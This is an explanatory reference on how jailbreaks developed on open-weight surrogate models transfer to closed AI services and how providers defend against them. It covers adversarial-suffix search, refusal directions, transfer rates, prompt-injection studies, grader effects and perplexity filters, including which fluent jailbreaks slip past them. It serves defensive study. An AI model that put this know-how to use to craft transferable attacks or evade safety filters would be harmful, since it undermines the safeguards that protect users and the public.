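# How closed AI models defend against attacks developed on open-weight models

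## Background: how an attack built on an open model can reach a closed one

An open-weight model is a large language model whose developer publishes its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone can download, run, inspect and modify it. A closed model is one whose developer keeps the parameters private and lets users reach it only through an app or an API, a programming interface that takes in text and returns text. Developers generally train both kinds to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt or technique that gets a model to help with such a request anyway.

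An attacker cannot look inside a closed model, but can download an open-weight model that works on much the same principles and has had similar training. The attacker can then develop attacks on it offline, limited only by time and hardware, and the closed model's provider can neither see this work nor charge for it. An open-weight model used this way is called a surrogate, and a prompt developed on a surrogate and sent unchanged to the closed model is called a transferred attack. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) showed that prompts tuned on open-weight models also worked, to some degree, on closed ones. Transferring an attack is only worthwhile if the closed model can do something the surrogate can't, since the attacker could otherwise just use the surrogate.

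### Three attackers

How hard a closed model is to attack depends on what the attacker has access to.

| The attacker has | What the attacker sees | What one attempt costs |
|---|---|---|
| Only a surrogate | Everything inside the surrogate, and nothing of the target until the finished prompt goes in | Computing time on the attacker's own machine, with no record at the provider |
| Many queries to the target | The target's answers, refusals and error messages | One API request, which the provider can charge for, log and hold against the account |
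| The target's parameters | Everything inside the target | Computing time, with no record at the provider if the attacker holds a copy |

In a query-based attack, the attacker sends many requests to the target and learns from its answers. In a white-box attack, the attacker works with the target's own parameters. Anyone can mount a white-box attack on an open-weight model, but only the provider's staff, testers with special access or someone who has stolen the parameters can mount one on a closed model. Researchers also use white-box attacks as a stress test, since a defence that withstands an attacker who can see everything should withstand one who sees less.

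*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the target, $L$, from the system on which the attacker builds the attack, $L_0$. The attack is direct if $L_0 = L$ and a transfer attack if $L_0 \neq L$. "Direct" here covers both query-based attacks, which leave a trail of requests for the provider to see, and white-box attacks, which may leave nothing.

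Attackers can also combine methods by starting with a prompt that worked on a surrogate and adjusting it based on the target's replies. The attack becomes query-based with the first adjustment. A defence that blocks unchanged prompts from a surrogate may therefore still fail against an attacker who is allowed a few hundred attempts to revise them.

### Why the search needs gradients

The best-known transferred attacks use an adversarial suffix, a string, often unintelligible to people, that an automated search finds and the attacker adds to a request to keep the model from refusing. Zou and colleagues looked for suffixes that would lead a model to respond affirmatively to any request, which is what "universal" means in their title. Transferability is a separate property, and means that a suffix works across models.

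There are too many possible suffixes to search by blind trial and error. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size used in Meta's Llama 2, a suffix of 20 tokens can take about $10^{90}$ forms. Gradients make the search manageable. For every number that goes into a calculation, a gradient gives how much the result would rise or fall if that number changed a little. When the result is the model's probability of complying, an attacker can use the gradient to find changes to the suffix that look likely to raise that probability.

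Computing gradients means working backwards through every layer of the network, which requires its parameters. A closed model's API returns text but not gradients. An attacker with only API access can still search by comparing answers, but needs extra requests to find the direction a gradient would have given. The attacker can instead compute gradients on an open model, called the surrogate, and hope the two models are similar enough for the attack to work on the closed one.

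### Where refusal sits inside an open model

Access to a model's parameters also allows interpretability research, which tries to work out what the model's internal activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer) represent. Two interpretability tools are relevant to refusal.

A refusal direction is a pattern in a model's activations that tracks, and can control, whether the model refuses. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) reported that removing this pattern made open chat models refuse far fewer of 100 harmful instructions, and that adding it made them refuse harmless ones. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of them active at a time, so researchers can study what each one responds to.

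The single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal and finds a distinct direction for each. Refusals based on safety or content policy are more similar to one another than to refusals of vague requests or of tasks beyond the model's abilities. The paper explains this pattern by a core of sparse autoencoder features that the categories share, plus features specific to each category. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two further results. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from the direction for refusal. Some jailbreaks stop the model from refusing even though it still represents the request as harmful.

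That last result may help defenders more than attackers. A provider can train an activation probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of its text, to detect signs of harm that no longer appear in the model's answer. An attacker can study only the surrogate's internals, and nobody outside the provider can directly check how well they match those of the closed model.

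### One request through a closed system

An attacker who practises on a downloaded chat model usually faces one safeguard, the model's training to refuse, while a closed service has several more. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, divides such safeguards into model-level mitigations, which change the model, and system-level mitigations, such as classifiers and user monitoring.

OpenAI published a description of its own arrangement on 18 November 2026, in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to a detailed Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company stacks four protections:

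- alignment, meaning that the model itself behaves as its developer intends
- security and isolation, which limit the files, tools and networks the model can touch
- blocking safeguards, which judge users' requests or the model's actions and stop the dangerous ones
- monitoring and response

If one layer fails, another should prevent the damage, limit it or alert someone who can step in. Isolation matters most while OpenAI is training a model. Once the public can use the model, the company relies mainly on alignment, classifiers and investigation after the fact.

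Suppose a harmful request with a suffix attached arrives at a service of this kind.

What a user can reach depends on their account. OpenAI reserves some of its stronger capabilities for vetted users, through its Daybreak programme for cyber defenders and its Rosalind programme for life scientists. According to *safety checks*, OpenAI's page for developers who build on GPT-5, OpenAI responds to a high-confidence violation by blocking the end user's identifier from its models, and it has no way to unblock it. After repeated violations, the developer's whole organisation can lose access. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, state that circumventing safeguards can itself lead to loss of access.

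An **input classifier** is a separate model that reads the request and can block it before the main model answers. A provider can also put a perplexity filter at this point. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, so gibberish scores high. Some providers use a constitutional classifier, which is trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules about allowed and forbidden content. All these checks block some harmless requests (false positives), and a provider with paying customers can tolerate only a limited number.

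If a request gets past the filters, the next defense is the model's own training to refuse, which is the layer that a surrogate most resembles. Providers can strengthen this layer with methods such as circuit-breaker training, a form of fine-tuning that disrupts the model's internal representations when it starts to produce harmful content. The layer can also get weaker from one release to the next. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged, in its safety documentation for those two models, that it had adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after their resistance to jailbreaks regressed.

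An outside test of the same Astra model shows that one layer can be weak while the full system still blocks requests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares versions with OpenAI's biological classifiers switched on and off. With the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused the requests in SecureBio's screening-evasion benchmark, a test of biological misuse. Versions with the full production safeguards refused every time, and an ordinary attacker using the API could not easily have told which layer was blocking the requests. SecureBio reported the early version's weakness, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

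Another check, the output classifier, reads the model's answer and can block it. If it reads only the answer, the suffix isn't in its input, so a suffix that made the model comply has no direct effect on the classifier. The attacker therefore needs an answer that is useful but looks harmless.

Some harmful answers will get out, so OpenAI also uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for users involved in cyberattacks, biological misuse or distillation (copying a model by training another on its outputs). 日本時事新聞 notes that looking afterwards lets investigators combine evidence from several accounts. OpenAI's *our commitment to community safety*, which deals mainly with threats of violence, says that cases with signs of serious real-world harm get a more in-depth investigation. Monitoring can't undo the first harmful answer, but it can lead the provider to close the attacker's account and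 help it find the weakness to fix.

### How researchers count successful attacks

Nearly every claim about these defences rests on an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack gets an answer that the study's grader judges harmful. The grader may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a safety classifier or a language model given grading instructions, and the choice can change the rate considerably.

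In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) measured how much the attack success rate depends on the grader. They ran eight common graders on the same 1,040 answers, which two open-weight models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, had given under a suffix attack. The success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. A human annotator put the two models at 4.2% and 5.0%, too close to rank one above the other. The HarmBench classifier gave Llama 2 the higher rate, 4.4% against 1.9%, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI's moderation tool gave Llama 3 the higher rate, 7.7% against 3.5%, and that difference remained significant after the correction.

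The HarmBench classifier missed fake news and fake reviews that the annotator had counted as harmful. The moderation tool checked answers without the requests, and flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. The success rate also depended on the scoring rule. When a language model graded answers from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 and above counted as successes, and 1.3% if only the top score did.

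The study used small, older models and a single annotator, so the exact percentages won't carry over to current systems. All eight graders scored an attack that edits the model's internals far above the suffix attack, though the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points depending on the grader. A drop from 90% to 5% under one grader is therefore good evidence that a defence had an effect, but a difference between 3% in one study and 6% in another may come from the graders alone.

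Reported success rates also depend on the number of tries. Some studies give the attacker one attempt per request, while others sample many answers and keep the best. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this mismatch to a medical trial that measures three-year survival under one treatment and two-year survival under another. If each try independently has a 5% chance of success, 50 tries have about a 92% chance of producing at least one success, so studies could report either number as the success rate of the same attack on the same model.

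Providers worry most about a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain such as biological weapons. An attacker only has to find it once and can then use it to ask question after question. Each study sets its own threshold for "most", so a technique that gets answers to six questions out of ten counts as universal in one study and as a failed attempt in another.

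## How often attacks transfer, and what transfer depends on

### The 2023 demonstration

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (July 2023) was the first large demonstration that suffixes found on open models also work on commercial ones. Zou and colleagues searched for suffixes on small open chat models from two families, Vicuna and Guanaco. They then added these suffixes to 388 harmful requests not used in the search and sent the combined prompts to five closed models.

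| Closed model | Request alone | Best of three short suffixes | At least one of four suffixes works |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 (Instant) | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

In the last column, the attacker gets four tries at each request, which makes success easier. For PaLM 2, the researchers also sampled eight answers per prompt and counted a success if any of them was harmful. But even with a single suffix, the attacker got harmful answers to more than a third of the requests from four of the five models, without access to the internals of any of them.

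Claude 2 is the exception, and one of the two possible reasons the paper discusses is an apparent content filter that rejected many requests before they reached the model. Zou and colleagues saw this filter in the chat interface but not in the API. They ran their Claude tests at a temperature of zero, which makes answers more repeatable. API users can normally choose this setting, which suggests that the tests went through the API. If they did, the filter explains none of the low rate. Zou and colleagues expected such filters to fail anyway once attackers targeted the filter and model together, as had happened with detectors in image recognition. Later work on input filters tested this prediction.

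The other reason is that Vicuna's developers had trained this surrogate on ChatGPT's answers, so it was in some sense a copy of GPT-3.5. In image recognition, attacks transfer much more easily between a model and its copy than between independently trained models. The 86.6% rate on GPT-3.5 may therefore reflect an unusually close surrogate, and the lower rates on GPT-4 and Claude 2 may be weak evidence about whether newer models are more robust. Zou and colleagues suggested building similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 to test this.

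### The challenge from 13 open models

*Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025) found that suffixes don't transfer reliably, although the 2023 paper had led many people to believe they do. The study tested 13 open models with up to 13 billion parameters. Six of these (two versions each of Llama 2, Gemma and Starling) had been trained for safety with preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. The other seven, including Vicuna, Guanaco and Koala, had not, and had mostly learned to refuse by imitating example answers.

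The researchers rebuilt three of the 2023 surrogate combinations and optimised three suffixes on each. They then measured how much the suffixes raised each model's attack success rate above its rate without one. The average gain was close to zero for all six preference-optimised models. Suffixes transferred to several of the other models, such as Koala and the smaller Guanaco, but not to OpenChat, even though it also lacked preference training. Results were similarly uneven for two other automated attack methods.

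This finding is consistent with the 2023 numbers. When Meade and colleagues copied the original setup, including its grader, which checked answers for set phrases, they got similar rates on the models both studies tested. Llama 2 again resisted the attacks, though the 2023 paper reports no transfer results for it. The studies reached different conclusions because the later one covered more models with serious safety training. Meade and colleagues also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 and saw little transfer to GPT-4. They drew almost no conclusions from either result, because OpenAI could have patched the models without announcing it and outsiders don't know what filters and instructions surround them.

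The near-zero transfer rates that Meade and colleagues found are probably due mostly to the models' general robustness, rather than to a barrier between models. In the same study, suffixes optimised directly on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 raised the success rate of attacks on it by only 4 percentage points on average, after searches of up to 24 hours. A model that resists a white-box attack will also resist the same kind of attack developed on another model.

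It is also uncertain whether preference optimisation makes models harder to attack. The researchers trained one 1.3-billion-parameter model both ways, and the preference-optimised version was as easy to attack as the other. They suspect that the model was too small or had too little data. Refusing plain harmful requests is also a poor guide to whether a model will resist attack. The researchers fine-tuned a base Llama 2 on answers from the safety-trained Llama 2, and the result refused such requests almost as reliably as models with preference training. Suffix attacks still succeeded against it within the first few steps of the search.

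### Recent closed models

Few published studies measure transfer to recent closed models, and some new attack papers still test mainly on old ones. For example, *TAO-Attack* (2026) reports an 82% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo and low rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two older Gemini models.

The most careful recent measurement concerns a neighbouring problem. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the attacker's action, such as sending an unauthorised email, and a program checked whether it had. This avoids most of the arguments about graders. The researchers optimised strings on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, kept tasks on which at least some strings had worked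 there, and replayed those strings on seven other models:

- On Qwen3-4B itself, the strings succeeded 48% to 61% of the time.
- On three larger Qwen models, they succeeded 22% to 36% of the time.
- On GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, they succeeded less than 2% of the time.
- On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the better of two sets of strings reached 7.7%.

A method that could query GPT-5 did better, succeeding in 4.7% of attempts. Across four separate runs, it succeeded at least once on 30% of the tasks. Query access wasn't the only difference, since this method also wrote fluent text, while the transferred strings were gibberish. Still, Hofer and colleagues take the failure of transfer to GPT-5 as a sign that needing query access to the target remains a meaningful barrier for attackers.

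The figures for jailbreaks vary much more. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) reports a 0% success rate on GPT-5 for existing attacks and 18.67% for the best version of its own. *JailBound* (2026) reports average transfer rates of 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.5, 32.9% on GPT-5.1 and 47.5% on Gemini 3 Pro, using an open Qwen2.5 model as the surrogate. These rates are far above the 2% in the prompt-injection study, but the tasks, attacks and ways of judging success all differ, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of them.

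A transfer rate also means little unless it is compared with the rate of harmful answers to the same requests without the attack. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports both rates for attacks hidden in images. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 26% of requests with the paper's attack image and 24% without any attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave them to 20% with the image and 30% without. The attack did almost nothing to GPT-5 and seems to have made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more cautious, but someone who saw only the 26% and the 20% would conclude that it transfers.

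Gibberish suffixes like those from 2023 now seem to fail on most GPT and Claude models. Some other transferred attacks still work, and results differ widely between providers. None of these studies covers models released late in 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which SecureBio tested.

### What happens inside a model when a suffix transfers

Some suffixes work almost everywhere and others almost nowhere, which averages don't show. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked for statistical differences between them. For each of four small open models, they optimised 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful questions. They then tried each model's 10,000 suffixes on the other 99 questions, which gave 990,000 combinations per model.

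Their three factors build on a model's refusal direction, $v$. The model's activations are $a$ for the bare request and $a'$ for the request with the suffix.

- **Refusal connectivity**, $\langle a, v \rangle$, is how strongly the request triggers the refusal direction before anyone adds a suffix.
- **Suffix push**, $\langle a, v \rangle - \langle a', v \rangle$, is how far the suffix moves the activations away from refusal.
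- **Orthogonal shift** is how far the suffix moves the activations in directions unrelated to refusal. It is the length of the part of $a' - a$ at right angles to $v$.

The table gives the strength of each factor when the statistical model includes all three. A coefficient of $c$ means that an increase of one standard deviation in that factor multiplies the odds of success by $e^c$, with the other factors at their averages.

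| Factor | Qwen 2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

Suffix push is the strongest factor in every model but Vicuna. A one-standard-deviation increase multiplies the odds of success by about 21 in Qwen and about 3 in Llama 3.2. In Vicuna, refusal connectivity has a larger effect, and requests that already trigger refusal strongly are much harder to jailbreak. Orthogonal shift has a weaker effect, which is positive in some models and negative in others. Ball and colleagues also found that a suffix transfers slightly better between questions with similar meanings, but this similarity explained less than 5% of the variation in any model.

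Those figures all describe transfer from one question to another within the same model. The researchers tested transfer between models on just one pair, Llama 3.2 and Qwen, with 9,900 combinations in each direction. From Llama 3.2 to Qwen, the factors were related to transfer much as they were within Qwen, with a coefficient of 1.34 for suffix push. In the other direction, so few attacks succeeded that no factor was statistically significant.

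Predicting jailbreaks from suffix push is also close to circular. A suffix that moves a model away from its refusal direction has more or less stopped it refusing, so a large push is partly what a successful jailbreak looks like inside the model. Push is therefore useful for understanding the mechanism, but less useful for forecasting which suffixes will work on a closed model, because only the provider can measure it there.

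### Strong attacks and similar models

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested how well a prompt's strength on the surrogate, which an attacker can measure, predicts its success on the target. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts of many kinds, not only suffixes, on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each model answered each prompt ten times, and a grader scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful they were. A prompt's strength was its average score on the surrogate, and it counted as a success on the target if at least one answer there scored 0.5 or higher.

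To compare two models, the researchers used 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt they found the 100 others that a model represents most similarly, and they drew a link to each. The similarity of two models is the number of links they share divided by the number of links that appear in either:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{|G_1 \cap G_2|}{|G_1 \cup G_2|}$$

where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the two sets of links. Because every prompt is harmless, the measure shouldn't depend on how the models refuse.

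Across the 380 pairs of models, a prompt's strength on one model better predicted its success on the other when the two models were more similar. No highly similar pair had weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Angell and colleagues measured transfer by how well strength on the surrogate separates prompts that work on the target from those that fail. A high score means that the surrogate is useful for testing attacks in advance, but the target can still refuse most of them.

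Training a surrogate on the target's harmless answers makes the two models more similar (in one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42), as the explanation for Vicuna and GPT-3.5 would predict. This gives providers a reason to restrict training on their models' answers. Angell and colleagues conclude that safety training alone can't solve the problem and argue for adding external classifiers.

Other evidence suggests that similarity between models predicts transfer less reliably for suffixes, particularly when the models come from different developers. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) compared transfer rates with models' similarity on harmful prompts. Within a family, more similar models shared far more attacks, with a rank correlation of +0.91. Across families, the correlation was −0.34, and the correlations for three other measures of similarity also turned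 negative. Attacks on closed models usually have to transfer across families, so I'd be wary of forecasting their success from similarity alone.

Attacks can fail to transfer even between nearly identical models. *Snare* (2026) reports that, in three model families, the success rate of suffixes that worked on a base model fell to zero on a copy to which the defenders had added a small trained adapter.

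Transfer also depends on how robust the source and target models are. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which 464 people wrote prompt injections by hand against 13 models. The organisers then replayed 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked 0% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models.

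There were only 44 of those Opus attacks, and participants could reuse a technique on different models, which would inflate the measured transfer. But Ball and colleagues saw the same asymmetry between Llama 3.2, the harder of their two models to attack, and Qwen. This asymmetry mostly favours closed providers, as long as their models are more robust than the open ones attackers practise on. Dziemian and colleagues were confident enough to publish 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models.

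### A test for defences

A transferred attack can fail because the defence has spoiled the match between surrogate and target, or because the target has become harder to attack by any route. The test that the rest of this reference uses to tell these apart is its own, and doesn't come from the papers it cites. *A defence acts on transfer itself if it lowers the success of surrogate-only attackers much more, in proportion, than that of attackers with access to the target.*

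The numbers below are invented to show how the test works.

| Invented example | Surrogate-only attacker | Attacker with access to the target |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 40% | 90% |
| Defence A | 5% | 85% |
| Defence B | 20% | 45% |

Defence A cuts the surrogate-only attacker's success rate by seven-eighths and barely affects the attacker with access, so its effect is specific to transfer. Defence B halves both rates, so it hardens the model generally. The comparison has to use proportional reductions because, in percentage points, B lowers the surrogate-only attacker's rate by 20 and the other attacker's by 45, which makes it look as if B works mainly against attackers with access.

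Which result is better depends on the attacks a provider expects. A provider worried only about transferred attacks should prefer A, which lets through a quarter as many of them as B. But A, unlike B, loses most of its protection once an attacker starts learning from the target's replies.

A fair comparison needs the same requests, grader and number of tries for both attackers, and the one with access must be free to adapt to the defence. For a closed model, that access usually means being able to query it. The attack success rate without the defence must also be well above zero, or the defence will have little to reduce. Many studies report only one of the two attackers, so they can't provide this comparison.

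AnchorRep retrains an open model so that its activations on harmful prompts stop resembling those of a second, fixed model. Wertheizer and colleagues tested it on five models, using attack suffixes from 20 source models. After retraining, transferred attacks succeeded at most 1.1% of the time. The largest drop was on Mistral, where the rate had been 36%. Attacks developed directly on the defended model also succeeded less often in 21 of 25 combinations of attack and model, so some of the effect comes from making the models harder to attack in general.

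Other direct attacks remained much more effective. One that refines fluent prompts based on the model's answers still succeeded 42% of the time on Llama 3, compared with 50% before the defence. Another succeeded 40% to 88% of the time on the two largest models, but it feeds numbers straight into the network, which an ordinary API doesn't allow. AnchorRep therefore resembles Defence A more than Defence B, at least against attackers who write fluent prompts. The evidence comes from open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and it is unknown whether the method would work on a model the size of GPT-5.

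## Perplexity filters against unreadable suffixes

The suffixes that Zou and colleagues found in 2023 were mostly gibberish, which suggested a defence that needs little compute. A filter could block any prompt with high perplexity, without judging whether the request is harmful.

### How the filter scores a prompt

A language model reads a text one token at a time and assigns a probability to each token, given the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. For a prompt $x$ of $n$ tokens,

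$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability of token $x_i$ after all the earlier ones. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and an unlikely token contributes more nats than a likely one. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to pick among 20 equally likely tokens.

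To filter a prompt, the provider measures its perplexity with a small language model such as GPT-2, blocks it if the perplexity exceeds a threshold, and otherwise passes it to the main model. The main model can also measure perplexity itself with little extra computation, because it already computes the required token probabilities.

Suppose a prompt has 60 ordinary tokens followed by a 20-token suffix. The numbers here are illustrative.

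| Text scored | Average per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| The 60 ordinary tokens | 3 nats | about 20 |
| The 20 suffix tokens | 9 nats | about 8,100 |
| The whole prompt | 4.5 nats | about 90 |
| A 20-token window, half of it suffix | 6 nats | about 400 |

The suffix is very improbable, but averaging over the whole prompt hides most of that, so a perplexity threshold of 1,000 would let the prompt through. Longer ordinary text lowers the average further.

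A windowed filter avoids this problem by cutting the prompt into short stretches, scoring each one, and using the highest score. Here, at least one 10-token window would contain only suffix and score about 8,100. The window size is a compromise because a long window can mix suffix with ordinary text, as in the last row of the table, while in a very short one a single rare name or typo can push a harmless prompt over the threshold.

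### The first tests, in 2023

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested both kinds of filter on five small open models. They used Zou and colleagues' method to optimise 20-token suffixes on two of the models, Vicuna and Guanaco, then tried the suffixes on all five. Each model computed the perplexity of the prompts sent to it. The threshold was the highest perplexity of any harmful request without a suffix in the test collection, so the filters let all of those requests through and left the model's refusal training to stop them.

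| Model | Attack success, no filter | Suffix prompts that passed the plain filter | Harmless prompts flagged, plain filter | Harmless prompts flagged, 10-token windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 0% | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 0% | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| Falcon | 70% | 0% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| ChatGLM | 4% | 1% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT | 12% | 0% | 7.6% | 7.1% |

The windowed filter blocked every suffix prompt on every model, but it flagged an average of 8.9% of ordinary instructions. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to lose about one harmless query in ten.

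"Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models" suggests running further checks on a prompt with high perplexity instead of blocking it. For example, another model can paraphrase the prompt, which tends to keep the meaning of a normal request but lose the exact tokens of a suffix. Paraphrasing cut the attack's success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 5%, the same as for requests without a suffix. It also made answers to ordinary instructions 10% to 15% worse, so it makes more sense to paraphrase only the flagged prompts. A user whose prompt is wrongly flagged then gets a somewhat worse answer instead of a refusal.

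Alon and Kamfonas approached the false positives differently in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (2023). They generated 1,407 suffix prompts on Vicuna, then used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of these and of about 175,000 harmless prompts from seven sources. Nearly 90% of the suffix prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. Some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, but many of these were very short, while a request with a suffix is fairly long.

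Alon and Kamfonas therefore gave a small decision-tree classifier two features, perplexity and length in tokens. After they excluded prompts whose suffix was still the search's placeholder, the classifier caught 355 of the 359 machine-made attacks in the test set. They compared it with a simple threshold using the F2 score, which penalizes missed attacks more than false alarms. With human-written jailbreaks left out, the best simple threshold scored 91.6% and the classifier scored 99.1%.

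The classifier caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test set. They were ordinary prose, so their GPT-2 perplexity scores were as low as those of other prose.

### Harmless text that scores high

Alon and Kamfonas found high perplexity for program code, mathematical expressions, misspelled English, irregular symbols, non-English text, and single words or short phrases taken out of a conversation. Even one typo can raise the perplexity of a short text. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2's perplexity for "This film is good" rises from 137 to 1,045 when an extra "d" is added to the last word.

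Encoded data, such as a file pasted in as a long run of letters and digits, should score high for the same reason. Text in a language that was rare in the scoring model's training data should also score high, even if it has no errors. A single threshold would therefore burden programmers and speakers of less common languages more than people who write standard English prose.

Even a small false positive rate can also produce far more false alarms than real detections. Suppose 100 prompts in a million carry a suffix. A filter that flags 8.9% of harmless prompts would stop about 89,000 of them to catch those 100. At 0.5%, it would still stop about 5,000. These figures are illustrative, but attacks are surely a small share of most providers' traffic, which is a good reason to send flagged prompts to another check.

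### What the filter still catches

The best evidence from a closed provider is Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which tested filters on emails containing prompt injections designed to make Gemini leak private data. The researchers scored only the email, the part an attacker controls, and set the threshold using harmless emails. They generated the attacks for this test with an automated search that produces unreadable strings.

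| Target | Where the attack was developed | Attacks caught | Harmless emails flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | On the target | 75% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | On the target | 68% | 1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | On Gemma 2, Google's open-weight model | 90% | 0.56% |

These false positive rates are far lower than those in the 2023 test. Emails vary less than chatbot prompts, so a threshold is easier to set. Shi and colleagues warn that a single threshold or window size may not suit prompts on every topic, and they list code, web addresses and mathematics as likely sources of false positives.

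Research on model fingerprints, which are queries that a model's owner can use to check whether someone else is running a copy, gives a rough indication of how well these filters would work in general chat. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) used Llama-3.2-1B, a very small public model, to score 128 machine-optimised fingerprints and real user queries from WildChat. The scores separated the two almost perfectly. The fingerprints weren't jailbreaks, but a search similar to Zou and colleagues' produced them.

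The filter does worse when automated attacks are designed to produce readable text. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) collected 1,012 suffix prompts from five attack methods, at least three of which are explicitly designed to produce fluent text. They paired these with 1,012 harmless prompts, chosen to have about the same perplexities as the fluent attacks. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

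Whole-prompt perplexity scored 0.46 to 0.51 across six open models, a result the benchmark's design largely guaranteed. Windowed filters did much better, at 0.77 to 0.91. Those figures use the best window size for each model, which ranged from 1 to 15 tokens, but a provider would have to choose a size without knowing which attack to expect.

Their own detector replaces the window with a running total:

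$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t)$$

Here $Z_t$ measures how uncertain the model is about the next token at position $t$, compared with its usual uncertainty while reading the provider's own fixed instructions. After a brief rise in uncertainty, the running total falls back towards zero, but a long, slight rise keeps adding to the total until it crosses a threshold. This method raised the AUROC from 0.77 to 0.88 on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, but the gain was smaller or absent on some other models. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the threshold without examples of the attack method they were testing, the detector was no better than windowed filters at separating attacks from harmless prompts.

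They also used the detector to decide which prompts to send to Llama Guard, a slower safety classifier. In a stream of 17,297 prompts, of which 4.2% were attacks, this avoided 42% of the calls to one version of Llama Guard with no loss in overall detection quality. All the attacks in that stream had suffixes, though. A jailbreak in ordinary prose could get a low score and never reach Llama Guard, so a provider that expects such jailbreaks should skip Llama Guard for low-scoring prompts only if another check covers them.

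In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested a windowed perplexity detector on 100 jailbreaks written in fluent prose, mostly gathered from public sources. The detector flagged none of the jailbreaks on any of six recent open models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, at any of five thresholds. The test produced 3,000 records, but they cover only 100 distinct prompts, so the sample is smaller than it looks. The detector missed the jailbreaks because their perplexities were at or below those of harmless prompts, so any threshold low enough to catch them would block most normal traffic. Pratap and colleagues still consider the filter suitable for the unreadable attacks it was built for.

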